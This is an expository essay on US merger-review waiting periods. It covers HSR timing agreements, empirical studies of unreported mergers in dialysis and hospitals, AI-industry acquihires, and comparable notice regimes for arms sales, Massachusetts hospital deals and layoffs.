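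The abandoned deals are the hardest to interpret, because companies drop mergers for many reasons. The agencies say they try to count only those dropped because of antitrust concerns. Sometimes the link is clear, as when TransDigm gave up its purchase of Stellant, a rival supplier of defense components, in July 2026 after the DOJ decided to block it, according to the department's notice (Justice Department, 2026).

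These 18 are also a small share of what the agencies investigate. Among the second-request investigations that Akin could trace in 2025, deals that closed without any agency statement were more than twice as common as abandonments, complaints and settlements combined. Some of those companies may have quietly changed their deals to satisfy agency staff. But a deal that receives a second request will probably still close, so companies have good reason to cooperate with the investigation.

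### What companies promise in a timing agreement

Companies usually negotiate a timing agreement, their promise to delay closing, soon after the second request arrives.

The FTC (2019) asks companies in its model agreement not to close until 60 to 90 days after they have substantially complied, and it warns that some investigations need longer. The companies must also give 30 days' notice before certifying compliance and again before closing. They may give the closing notice no more than 40 days ahead, and only if they honestly expect to be able to close by then. Otherwise a company still waiting for approval in China could make the FTC go to court months too early.

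The companies also agree in advance to a temporary restraining order. If the FTC sues before the closing date, they will not close until at least the fifth business day after the judge rules on a preliminary injunction. The FTC says this saves both sides a separate dispute over whether the companies may close while the judge is deciding.

The FTC gives up little in return. Its staff promise to keep talking with the companies and to consider reasonable proposals to narrow the second request. But the agreement does not bind the commissioners, who can sue before or after the agreed date.

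Because a timing agreement is only a contract, the statutory period still ends on its usual date. A company that broke the agreement after that date would not be violating the HSR Act and presumably would not owe the Act's daily penalties. The agency's protection is mostly practical, since it knows the planned closing date a month ahead and can go to court before then.

Timing agreements can also cause trouble for the companies, because they don't extend the HSR waiting period, and a merger contract often obliges the buyer to close within a few days after that period expires. Rooney, Turteltaub and colleagues (2019), in *Second-Request Timing Agreements Do Not Extend the HSR Waiting Period*, warn that a seller could insist on closing when the buyer has promised the government not to, or that a party with second thoughts could use the missed date as an excuse to abandon the deal. They advise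 companies to write the timing agreement into the closing conditions.

The Justice Department (2026) published its own new model in July 2026. Under it, the DOJ asks companies to wait 60 days after compliance, twice the statutory 30. Under its previous model, which it adopted in 2022 but never published, it asked for 90. The new model also sets a timetable for the DOJ's "targeted" second requests, an optional phased review in which the companies hand over the most important material first. Within 21 days of receiving all of that material, the DOJ offers a meeting with the division's leadership, and within another 14 days it says whether it will close the investigation, narrow it or carry on. The companies could have an answer in 35 days, without the expense of complying with the whole second request.

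Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* points out how much control the DOJ keeps. The DOJ decides which documents count as a priority, and the 35 days do not start until both companies have delivered everything. If the DOJ then continues its investigation, the companies have paid for a rushed production and must still comply in full.

Under this model, the companies agree that if the DOJ sues, they will not close until the tenth day after a court enters judgment, and then only if the court has not prohibited the merger. The DOJ "need not seek a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction", because the companies have already promised to do what either order would require.

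### When signing is worth it

No law requires companies to sign a timing agreement. But if they refuse, according to *After Responding to the Second Request*, a chapter on merger practice, the staff have to assume that they may need to sue before the 30 days run out, so they may stop negotiating and start preparing for court. Lawyers sometimes regard a refusal as a "hardball tactic". The National Law Review's *THE LATEST* (2018) adds that the agency will not consider settlements as it would if it had more time. The FTC warns that companies in a hurry may lose their chance to meet the commissioners, who will be busy deciding whether to sue.

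A simple calculation shows when the extra wait makes commercial sense. Suppose a merger would bring the companies a gain of $100 million, and each month of delay costs them $2 million. The staff ask for 60 days after compliance instead of 30, so signing costs $2 million. Let *p* be the chance of losing the deal if the companies refuse to sign, and *q* the chance if they sign. In millions of dollars:

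- Refusing is worth 100 × (1 − *p*).
- Signing is worth 100 × (1 − *q*) − 2.

Signing is better only if 100 × (*p* − *q*) is more than 2, which means it has to reduce the chance of losing the deal by more than 2 percentage points.

| Chance of losing the deal if they refuse | Chance if they sign | Value of refusing | Value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | $70 million | $73 million |
| 30% | 29% | $70 million | $69 million |
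| 0%, because the agency cannot sue | 0% | $100 million | $98 million |

With the FTC's 90 days, the delay would cost $4 million, so signing would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of losing the deal by more than 4 percentage points. If the agency could not sue, it would pose no risk to the deal, and the companies would gain nothing by signing. On this account, companies accept the longer wait because they fear the agency might sue at the end of the shorter one.

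The calculation leaves out several things. A lawsuit is expensive even for companies that win, and Akin tells its clients to allow another five to seven months to defend a deal in court, so avoiding a lawsuit is worth more than the table shows. But the staff might use the extra month to build a better case, which would make *q* higher than *p*. Companies that often merge may also want to stay on good terms with the agency.

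The biggest omission is that the staff can also offer to excuse the companies from searching some executives' files, which may save a lot of money. An agency that could demand documents but never sue might still persuade companies to sign a timing agreement in exchange for a lighter second request. So "never" holds only if the lawsuit is the agency's only source of pressure. Still, such an agency could expect companies to accept a delay only if it cost them no more than the paperwork, and they would have no reason to sell a factory or drop the deal to satisfy it.

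### Lawsuits after the waiting period ends

The agencies can still sue after the waiting period ends, and the HSR Act sets no deadline for doing so. The FTC tried to use this in 2021, when companies reported 3,520 transactions, more than twice as many as the year before. That August it announced that it could not fully investigate every deal in the time available, and it began sending some companies form letters warning that its investigation was still open and that they would close their deals at their own risk. The letters gave the FTC no new power, and a company that received one could still close as soon as its waiting period ended, so they mattered only to companies that thought the FTC might actually sue later.

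Facebook, now Meta, agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion in April 2012. The FTC investigated and let the deal through that August. Eight years later, in December 2020, the FTC sued, alleging that Meta had kept an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram and the messaging service WhatsApp, and asked the court to make Meta sell both.

The case went to trial in 2025. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta that November because the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling did not decide whether the FTC should have stopped the Instagram purchase in 2012. At that time, the FTC could have argued that the merger might substantially lessen competition in the future. Because it brought the later case under monopoly law, it had to prove that Meta held monopoly power in a market that had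 changed greatly since 2012. If the FTC had won, a judge would still have had to separate Instagram from a company that had run it for more than a decade.

The threat of a late lawsuit may still make some companies more careful before they merge, but it does much less for the people a merger harms in the meantime. An agency with limited staff also has to choose between reopening old deals and reviewing new ones.

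### Lawsuits by states and private parties

States and private parties can also sue, as well as the federal agencies. Section 16 of the Clayton Act lets anyone threatened with loss or damage from an antitrust violation ask a federal court for an injunction, and many states also have their own antitrust laws. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court held that when a state sues, a court can order a company to sell what it bought. California had sued the supermarket owner American Stores the day after the FTC gave final approval to its merger with a rival chain.

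States can therefore challenge a merger when a federal agency is unwilling to. They can also bring their own case alongside a federal one. When the grocery chains Kroger and Albertsons tried to merge, a federal judge in Oregon granted the FTC a preliminary injunction on December 10, 2024. The same day, a state judge in Seattle blocked the merger in a separate case that Washington State had brought under its own law. Albertsons called off the deal the next day.

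But states often have a weaker version of the six parts. Because HSR filings are confidential, a state may not learn of a merger before the public does. Washington and Colorado responded in 2025 with laws that require some companies to send them copies of their federal filings. A state that sues alone under Section 16 must also meet the ordinary test for an injunction, which includes showing irreparable harm. Few attorneys general have as many antitrust lawyers as the FTC or the DOJ.

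Private parties face higher barriers. They cannot issue a second request, so they may have to sue before seeing the companies' documents. They must also show that the loss of competition would harm them. A competitor that merely fears a more efficient rival has no case. Customers have a better claim, but many are reluctant to sue a supplier they depend on.

One customer did sue its supplier and win. In 2012 JELD-WEN, a door manufacturer, bought one of its two competitors in doorskins, the molded panels that cover the front and back of a door. The DOJ reviewed the deal and took no action. Steves and Sons, a door maker that bought its doorskins from JELD-WEN, sued in 2016 after prices rose and quality declined. A jury found the merger illegal, and a judge ordered JELD-WEN to sell a factory in Pennsylvania. JELD-WEN completed the sale in January 2025, more than twelve years after the merger.

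## What happened when the power to block stayed but the waiting period went

Most American mergers are too small to report under the HSR Act. The agencies can still sue over them, but they get no notice, and the companies don't have to wait. Small mergers therefore offer a way to estimate what notice and delay add to the power to sue.

Judging by the raw figures, waiting periods seem to add a lot to the power to block. Reportable deals make up at most about a fifth of US deal activity, but according to the FTC, 16 of the 18 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 concerned reported mergers. But the smaller mergers that go unreported may do less harm, so a fair test has to compare similar deals with and without a filing.

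### The 2001 increase in the reporting threshold

Congress made such a comparison possible when it raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from around $10–15 million to $50 million, starting in February 2001. It didn't change the ban on anticompetitive mergers. A $30 million merger of close competitors was as unlawful after the change as before, but the companies no longer had to report it in advance.

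In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used the change to study about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. He separated the "newly exempt" mergers, which companies would have had to report only under the old threshold, from those large enough to need a filing throughout the period. The yearly averages below come from his *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018), except the last row, which follows from the two rows above it.

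| Yearly average | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Always reportable, 1994–2000 | Always reportable, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Investigations per 100 mergers | 7.5 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

The agencies kept investigating large mergers at about the same rate, so they had not lost interest in mergers generally. They had the same right as before to investigate newly exempt mergers, but their rate of doing so fell by 90 percent. The counts of 160 and 12 are partly estimates, because Wollmann could see only the DOJ's investigations of unreported deals and doubled that number to allow for the FTC's.

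He then looked at whether companies had changed their behavior. The total number of mergers fell in both groups after 2001, so a simple count would be misleading. He compared same-industry mergers, which are more likely to combine competitors, with other mergers. Among newly exempt deals, the two kinds had risen and fallen together before 2001, but afterward same-industry mergers became much more common relative to the rest. The large deals showed no such change. Wollmann estimates that there were about 324 extra same-industry mergers a year. His estimate falls to 235 when he leaves out deals worth more than $150 million, and to 241 when he leaves out software companies.

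The agencies could not have blocked that many mergers. Before 2001, companies abandoned only about 13 mergers of any size each year because of a lawsuit or the threat of one. Wollmann concludes that nearly all of the extra mergers were deals companies would not have attempted under the old threshold. If he is right, the power to sue had been discouraging hundreds of mergers that never reached an agency, and it stopped doing so once companies expected nobody to notice.

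In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Alec Stapp (2019) accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but disputes that they harmed competition. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code, and these codes are so broad that two funeral homes at opposite ends of the country would count as competitors. In 52 of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, the four-digit industry was at least 100 times the apparent size of the market in which the companies had fixed prices. Stapp adds that companies may have bought more small targets because deals had become cheaper and less uncertain. He also notes that the agencies block too few mergers to show whether the change affected blocking.

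The broad codes are a serious problem for measuring harm, as Wollmann acknowledges, but less of a problem for his finding about deterrence. Savings on paperwork should have encouraged small mergers of every kind, but the increase was concentrated in mergers between companies in the same industry, which had the most to fear from an antitrust review. Some of those companies may have feared a review even though their merger was harmless, so the old threshold may have deterred harmless mergers as well as harmful ones.

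Later work finds a similar pattern. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann examined 73,685 deals that he had left out of the original study because the companies never published the prices. Same-industry mergers rose relative to other mergers after 2001 in this group too. Companies also became more secretive, and by the end of the period deals with unpublished prices had increased by nearly 50 percent relative to deals with published ones. This fits the warnings many law firms gave clients that announcing a sensitive deal could alert the agencies to it. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries that were more and less exposed to the new threshold over two decades. It links the change to more same-industry deals and more repeat buyers, but the pattern differs sharply between manufacturing-type industries and services, which a single average for the whole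 economy hides.

### Whether blocking deters more than settling

In *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow* (2009), Jo Seldeslachts, Joseph Clougherty and Pedro Barros used merger records from many countries to study which decisions by competition authorities deter companies from merging. They found that after an authority prohibited mergers, companies notified fewer of them in later periods. When it allowed mergers with conditions, notifications did not fall and may have risen slightly.

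This makes sense because a buyer that expects to settle by selling 35 gas stations may still make a good profit from the rest, while a prohibition would end the whole deal. The study supports the idea that companies respond mainly to the power to stop a merger. But a fall in notifications is an imperfect measure of deterrence because it counts harmless mergers along with harmful ones. Authorities may also prohibit more deals near the end of a merger boom, when the number of deals would soon have fallen anyway.

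### Dialysis clinics

Wollmann's next study dealt with much of the criticism of his first by looking at one industry, dialysis, in detail. Dialysis clinics filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients typically go three times a week for four hours at a time, so they can't travel far, and a market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. If one buys the other, the deal ends local competition but is far too small to have to be reported. Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics compete for patients mainly on quality of care.

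*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann 2020) followed every US dialysis provider from 1996 to 2017. Companies tried to buy more than 4,000 clinics, and about half of these attempted purchases were part of deals large enough to report. The reporting rule was based on the value of the whole deal, so a chain buying hundreds of clinics had to file regardless of competition in each clinic's town. A chain buying one clinic usually did not have to file, even if the purchase would create a local monopoly.

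He used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) to calculate how much each purchase would increase concentration in the local market. The increase is twice the product of the two sides' market shares, in percentage points. If ten clinics have equal shares and two of them merge, the index rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. If a town's only two clinics split the patients equally and then merge, it rises by 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000.

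When companies had to report a deal, the FTC's response closely followed this number. It left alone purchases in places where the two companies did not compete, and it blocked more than 80 percent of those that would have created a monopoly. When companies did not have to report, the FTC blocked fewer than 2 percent of the purchases that would have created a monopoly. In all, the FTC blocked around 300 purchases, usually by making the buyer divest the clinic as a condition of the larger deal.

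Patients did worse after the unreported deals that greatly increased concentration. In Wollmann's later summary of *How to Get Away with Merger*, the share of patients who survived fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86 percent, and the share who went to the hospital rose by 4 points from a base of 64 percent. Both measures are adjusted for how ill the patients were, and both had been stable before the purchases. Wollmann also modeled what would have happened if companies had reported every dialysis deal. He estimates benefits of about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, and only about $10 million in extra costs for the agencies, partly because he expects companies to stop proposing deals that the FTC would block. The calculation leaves out what companies would spend on the filings.

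The gap between reported and unreported purchases may partly reflect the FTC's priorities rather than its ignorance of the unreported ones. In a large deal, the agency can settle what happens to 30 clinics in one negotiation, while a lawsuit over a single $4 million clinic might take nearly as much staff time as a much bigger case. But priorities would have to be very lopsided to explain, on their own, why the enforcement rate for purchases that created monopolies fell from over 80 percent when they were reported to under 2 percent when they were not.

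### Hospitals, where somebody else may notice

By contrast, a study of hospitals found no evidence that prices rose more after unreported mergers than after reported ones. In *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (2023), Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, two of whom worked at the FTC, examined 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016, using insurance claims and the FTC's internal records of which deals companies had reported. Prices rose by about 5 percent on average after a merger, compared with prices at similar hospitals that had not merged.

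They suggest that health insurers may have tipped off the agencies. Hospital bills are a large part of an insurer's costs, so an insurer has good reason to complain about a merger whether or not the hospitals file. State attorneys general may also hear about local hospital deals and tell the agencies. By contrast, few people outside the industry would notice the sale of one dialysis clinic.

The hospital result is weaker than it looks. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizable difference for mergers between hospitals that competed closely for patients, which are the mergers most likely to raise prices. Some nonprofit hospitals also avoided filing because of how they structured their mergers, so the unreported group included large deals that would have been hard to miss even without a filing. But if insurers did keep the agencies informed, a formal filing matters most in markets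 where nobody who could lose from a merger is watching for one.

### Deals that companies design to avoid filing

Some companies also arrange their deals to stay below the reporting threshold. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40 percent more deals just below the threshold than they would expect from the number of deals at surrounding prices.

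Round-number prices complicate this kind of count. Wollmann had decided against a similar test of the 2001 change because 293 deals in his data were worth exactly $50 million and only a handful were worth slightly more or less. But since 2005 the threshold has moved regularly with the size of the economy, so it seldom falls on a number that negotiators would choose anyway.

The HSR rules forbid companies from manipulating a deal's price to avoid a filing, but a company may be able to avoid one without stating a false price. Kepler and his coauthors found that deals just below the threshold more often included payments that depended on later events, jobs or other compensation for the target's managers, and longer insurance coverage for its directors. Such terms give the companies more room to assign a low value to the deal. After these deals, share values, profit margins and product prices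 rose for both the buyers and their competitors. That looks more like weaker competition than greater efficiency among the buyers, which should have left their competitors worse off.

These results apply to deals that companies had a reason to steer under the threshold, and those are probably worse than the average small merger. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, tried to avoid this problem by studying purchases of publicly traded companies, whose prices are harder to manipulate. They still found that buyers and their competitors spent less on research and produced fewer patents after unreported mergers than after reported ones.

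A buyer can also avoid a filing on a much larger deal by licensing a company's technology and hiring some of its staff instead of buying it. In December 2025 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, announced a $17 billion deal with Groq, a startup that makes chips for running them. Nvidia got a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. The price was far above the reporting threshold for an outright purchase. According to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the companies apparently did not file because of how they structured the deal.

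Lawyers call this an "acquihire". A news report carried by LexisNexis lists similar deals, including a $650 million deal through which Microsoft hired its top AI executive and Meta's $15 billion deal to hire the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

Rule 801.90 lets the agencies judge a deal by its substance and disregard any device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding a filing. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia that the Groq deal may have broken this rule. But the rule applies only if the purpose was to avoid a filing, and Nvidia could argue that it wanted only Groq's engineers and designs.

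In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would investigate acquihires in the technology industry, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). He added that no single rule could determine when hiring people becomes an acquisition, and that the FTC might issue guidance. As of February, Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) found little guidance or litigation on how the Act applies to AI acquihires.

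The DOJ opened an investigation of the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a New York Times story summarized by Reuters in *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. The investigation was still open in September, nine months after the announcement.

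### Whether notice or delay matters more

The 2001 change removed notice and the waiting period together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The dialysis study has the same limit, because a company that had to file also had to wait.

Wollmann thinks the FTC lacked information. He believes it enforces the law well when it learns of a merger before closing, and hardly at all when it doesn't. Lawyers' advice supports this view. Besides warning clients about announcements, some told them not to raise prices or drop products right after an unreported merger, in case an angry customer called the agencies. That advice would make little sense if the agencies could do nothing about a completed merger. The hospital study also suggests that notice matters, because informal tips may have kept the agencies informed about mergers that had no waiting period.

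Other evidence suggests that delay matters. In the El Paso case, and under the FTC's notice program of the late 1960s, officials knew about mergers but had no way to delay them. The DOJ has the same problem with the Groq deal. Nvidia announced the deal publicly, so the DOJ didn't need a filing to find out about it, but Ross and his colleagues could start work at Nvidia while the DOJ was still asking questions. If the DOJ decides that the deal was unlawful, a judge will have trouble putting Groq's old team back together.

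The most likely explanation is that the agencies needed both notice and a waiting period. They rarely started a case without notice, and they often couldn't get a useful remedy in the cases they did start unless the merger was delayed. A cleaner test would compare similar mergers with notice alone and with notice plus a waiting period, but no change in American law has produced those two groups.

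### When harmless deals had to wait the full 30 days

On February 4, 2021, the agencies stopped granting early termination to deals in the first 30 days. Two FTC officials, Petrizzi and Johnson, attributed the pause to the change of administration and an unprecedented number of filings. They said the agencies could still release a deal early after a second request if the investigation had resolved their concerns. The suspension was supposed to be temporary, but it lasted four years.

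| Fiscal year | Requests for early termination | Granted | Share granted | Deals that got a second request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,507 | 1,107 | 73% | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 1,133 | 861 | 76% | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 2,124 | 417 | 20% | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 1,345 | 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 780 | 0 | 0% | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 858 | 3 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 911 | 265 | 29% | 2.1% |

The agencies resumed early termination in February 2025, and Ferguson told Congress that the FTC had no wish to be "even a speed bump" for harmless deals, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). The 29 percent grant rate for fiscal 2025 understates the recovery, because companies had reported more than a third of that year's deals before February. If companies requested early termination at a steady rate throughout the year, the agencies granted nearly half of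 the requests made after it resumed.

The 780 requests in 2023 also understate how many deals the suspension delayed, since many companies had stopped asking. In fiscal 2019, 53 percent of all reported deals received early termination. The same share in 2023 would have been about 950 deals, and the agencies issued only 37 second requests that year. If early termination would have saved each of the 950 deals two weeks, companies spent about 13,000 extra days waiting that year, mostly for reviews that led to no second request. Even a short delay could be expensive for a company whose financing was about to expire.

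The suspension is evidence about the harm from delay, but it does not test the power to block, because the agencies had notice of these deals and could sue over them before, during and after the suspension. The suspension changed how long companies had to wait once the staff had no more questions. The extra days could have helped if the staff had used them to catch problems they would otherwise have missed, but second requests did not become more common while early termination was unavailable. That comparison is rough, because the surge in filings in 2021 left the staff less time for each deal.

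The hospital study gives one reason to think the agencies had sometimes released deals too soon. Brand and colleagues found that prices rose by about 9 percent after mergers that received early termination, but did not rise significantly after mergers that waited the full first period without a second request. A few more days of waiting could hardly have kept prices down for years, so the difference more likely came from which mergers the agencies chose to release early. Among mergers of hospitals that shared few patients, about 60 percent of those involving large hospital systems received early termination, compared with about 40 percent of those involving small ones. The staff may have looked mainly for overlapping patients and missed the bargaining power that a large system gains over insurers in other ways. In that case, holding those mergers for the full 30 days would have helped only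 if someone had used the time to look for a different kind of harm.

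## Waiting periods in which no one has a usable power to block

Companies that wait under the HSR Act always face two agencies that can sue them. Other laws impose a wait without giving anyone that kind of power. Congress gets notice of large arms sales but can stop one only by overriding the president's veto. A Massachusetts commission studies hospital mergers that it can't forbid. Workers in most rich countries get advance notice of layoffs, but they have no right to keep their jobs.

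### Arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the president to notify Congress before the government sells major weapons abroad or licenses an American company to do so. The notice goes to the Speaker of the House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), the government must then wait 30 calendar days before it completes the sale, or 15 days for NATO members and five other close partners, including Israel and Japan. For most buyers, the rule covers major defense equipment worth at least $14 million and other defense goods or services worth at least $50 million. The waiting period continues to run when Congress is in recess.

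During the wait, Congress can forbid the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. If the Senate committee hasn't reported on a resolution within ten days, any senator who supports it can ask the full Senate to take it up. The House has no equivalent procedure, so its committee can block a resolution by not acting on it. If both chambers pass a resolution, it goes to the president, who proposed the sale and can veto the resolution. Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto, so 34 senators are enough to uphold it.

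Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. Members introduced 274 resolutions of disapproval between 1974 and May 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2022). The only joint resolution that became law led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan until at least early 1986.

Congress used to have a stronger power under a 1974 law, which let a simple majority in each chamber stop an arms sale without the president being able to veto the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress could not use a similar device, and in 1986 Congress changed the arms law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress had blocked no sales under the stronger rule either, so if blocked sales are the only measure, the change seems to have made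 no difference.

That measure leaves out the concessions presidents made to avoid a defeat. In 1981 the House voted 301–111 against selling surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia. Reagan then made written commitments about the sale, and the Senate let it go ahead by 52 votes to 48. Congress later required the president to certify, before the aircraft were delivered, that those commitments had been met.

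Five years later, under the weaker rule, Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 2,600 missiles, including 800 shoulder-fired Stingers. The Senate voted 73–22 to block the sale and the House 356–62. Reagan vetoed the resolution, but on the same day he promised to leave out the Stingers. Two weeks later, 66 senators voted to override the veto, one short of the two-thirds they needed. Congress had therefore changed the sale but not blocked it, and the rest of it went ahead.

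Most objectors have far less support than that. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to push through 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

Another weakness in the law is that the president can skip the waiting period by declaring that an emergency requires an immediate arms sale and giving Congress a detailed justification. Presidents rarely did this before 2019. The Biden administration did it for sales to Ukraine and Israel, and in March 2026 the second Trump administration did it for sales to four countries. Two months later it approved another $8.6 billion in emergency sales to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, as Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms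 sales to Middle East countries* (2026) reports.

### Informal holds on arms sales

Congress has had more success with a practice that no statute requires. Since 1976 the executive branch has told the two foreign affairs committees about major sales before sending formal notice. Under a system the State Department set up in 2012, the committees usually learn of a sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. When the chair or senior minority member of either committee has objected, which is called placing a hold, the department has generally held back the notice until the two sides settled the matter.

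A hold has no legal force, but it can last much longer than 30 days. JNS's *Congress has secretly blocked US arms sales to Turkey for years* cites a 2020 Defense News report that the four committee leaders, who came from both parties, had been secretly holding up arms sales to Turkey for almost two years. Turkey had lost its place in the American F-35 fighter program in 2019.

Committee leaders can also use a hold to bargain. In a letter to the secretary of state, Risch (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate committee, listed two conditions for clearing a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. He wanted confirmation that Turkey had delivered its papers ratifying Sweden's entry into NATO, and a promise that the department would return to its normal process for notifying Congress of arms sales. He cleared the sale once he had both.

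Holds worked because administrations chose to respect them, perhaps to avoid a public fight or to keep the committees' goodwill for other business, but that restraint has weakened. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What’s Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* describes how the second Trump administration bypassed holds on sales to Israel and the United Arab Emirates in 2025. In June 2026 the administration went ahead with more than $700 million in equipment for Turkey over the objections of Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Meeks said in a statement published by the committee's Democrats that the State Department hadn't declared an emergency or given him a written reason.

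In September 2026 Meeks placed a hold on a $2.8 billion sale to Israel that included 40,000 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each. Everett and Mueller (2026) reported in *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel* that his Senate counterpart, Jeanne Shaheen, had been holding the same sale since July. Lee (2026), in *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs*, expected Meeks's hold to make little difference because the secretary of state could declare an emergency.

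Holds have stopped sales for long periods and won concessions, while the formal power, a resolution of disapproval, has never blocked a sale. But a hold depends on the administration's reluctance to ignore it, and lawmakers whose holds the administration has bypassed have had little recourse except the resolution.

### Hospital mergers in Massachusetts

A 2012 Massachusetts law requires hospitals and large doctors' groups to give at least 60 days' notice of a merger or another major change. The notice goes to the state attorney general, a state health data agency and the Health Policy Commission, an independent agency. If the commission expects a significant effect on costs or competition, it can carry out a full review. The deal then can't close until 30 days after the commission's final report.

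The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission can demand information, publish its findings and refer the deal to the attorney general, who can sue. It cannot stop a merger itself, as Becker's Hospital Review noted when the commission found that another Boston hospital's purchase was unlikely to raise costs. The commission also hopes that its reviews will persuade companies to "take steps to minimize negative impacts" on their own (2017).

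The law's first full review covered plans by Partners HealthCare, the largest hospital system in the state, to buy South Shore Hospital and a doctors' group called Harbor Medical Associates. Partners disputed the preliminary findings in January 2014. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission published its final report, *Review of Partners HealthCare System’s Proposed Acquisitions of South Shore Hospital* (2014), on February 19. According to AP (2014), the commission found that the purchases would raise health spending by at least $23 million to $26 million a year and probably reduce competition. The commission referred the purchases to the attorney general, Martha Coakley.

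Coakley's office was already investigating Partners. In June 2014 she agreed to a settlement that would let Partners buy South Shore and two hospitals north of Boston, in return for limits on its power over prices. A court had to approve the deal. CommonWealth Beacon's *Commission to comment on Partners AG deal* reports that the commission announced it would comment on the settlement and estimated that the purchase of the two northern hospitals would add another $15.5 million to $23 million in spending. Its comment to the court drew on four reports it had completed over the previous year.

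After an election, Maura Healey replaced Coakley as attorney general in January 2015 and gained the power to sue. Within days she asked the court to reject Coakley's settlement, and she said her office was ready to sue if Partners tried to buy South Shore anyway. Judge Janet Sanders refused to approve the settlement the same week. In February Partners gave up the South Shore purchase.

Healey's threat probably mattered most. The judge's refusal to approve the settlement left Partners open to a lawsuit but didn't forbid the merger. If Coakley had still been in office, she and Partners might have negotiated a new settlement with tighter limits. The commission's influence is harder to measure. Its estimates gave opponents of the settlement official numbers to use, and the judge had the estimates when she ruled. But the attorney general didn't need the commission to tell her about the deal, and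 Coakley settled even though she already had the commission's estimate for South Shore.

A later purchase by Partners supports this reading. In January 2018 the commission estimated that buying Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a specialty hospital, would raise spending by $20.8 million to $61.2 million a year. Because Partners had a dominant market share, the law required the commission to refer the deal to the attorney general, according to MHA's *HPC Refers Partners-Mass Eye and Ear Merger to AG* (2018). Healey was still in office but did not sue, and without a suit the commission's critical report and referral were not enough to stop the purchase, which Partners completed that spring. The antitrust case may have been weaker, since a specialty hospital competes less directly with Partners' general hospitals.

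### Advance notice of layoffs

Every member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, requires employers to give workers some notice of a layoff. In the United States, employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. In Sweden, the legal minimum ranges from one to six months, depending on how long the person has worked for the employer. Swedish workers can challenge an unfair dismissal, but a shortage of work counts as a valid reason. A worker who is no longer needed therefore usually can't stop the layoff, but can use the notice period to look for another job.

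Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, tested whether longer notice helps laid-off workers. They used a rule in Swedish collective agreements for white-collar workers that gives six extra months' notice to employees with ten years' service who are at least 55 when the employer gives notice. Workers given notice just before and just after turning 55 have much the same careers and prospects, so a sudden difference in how they fare at that age is probably due to the extra notice. Comparing all workers with long and short notice would be misleading, because those with long notice tend to be older and more senior.

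The workers entitled to longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs. Cederlöf and colleagues attribute these benefits to the notice itself, which let people search while they were still employed, when searching was more effective than after losing a job. Employers sometimes pay severance in place of some of the notice, but the extra money does not seem to explain the benefits, because larger severance payments delayed the next job and had no effect on wages.

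Employers paid for some of this, because workers who knew they were leaving produced less and the company had to keep them in jobs it no longer needed. The researchers conclude that the gains still seem to outweigh the losses. They studied older Swedish office workers with long service, who may find it unusually hard to get hired once unemployed, so younger workers might gain less from extra notice.

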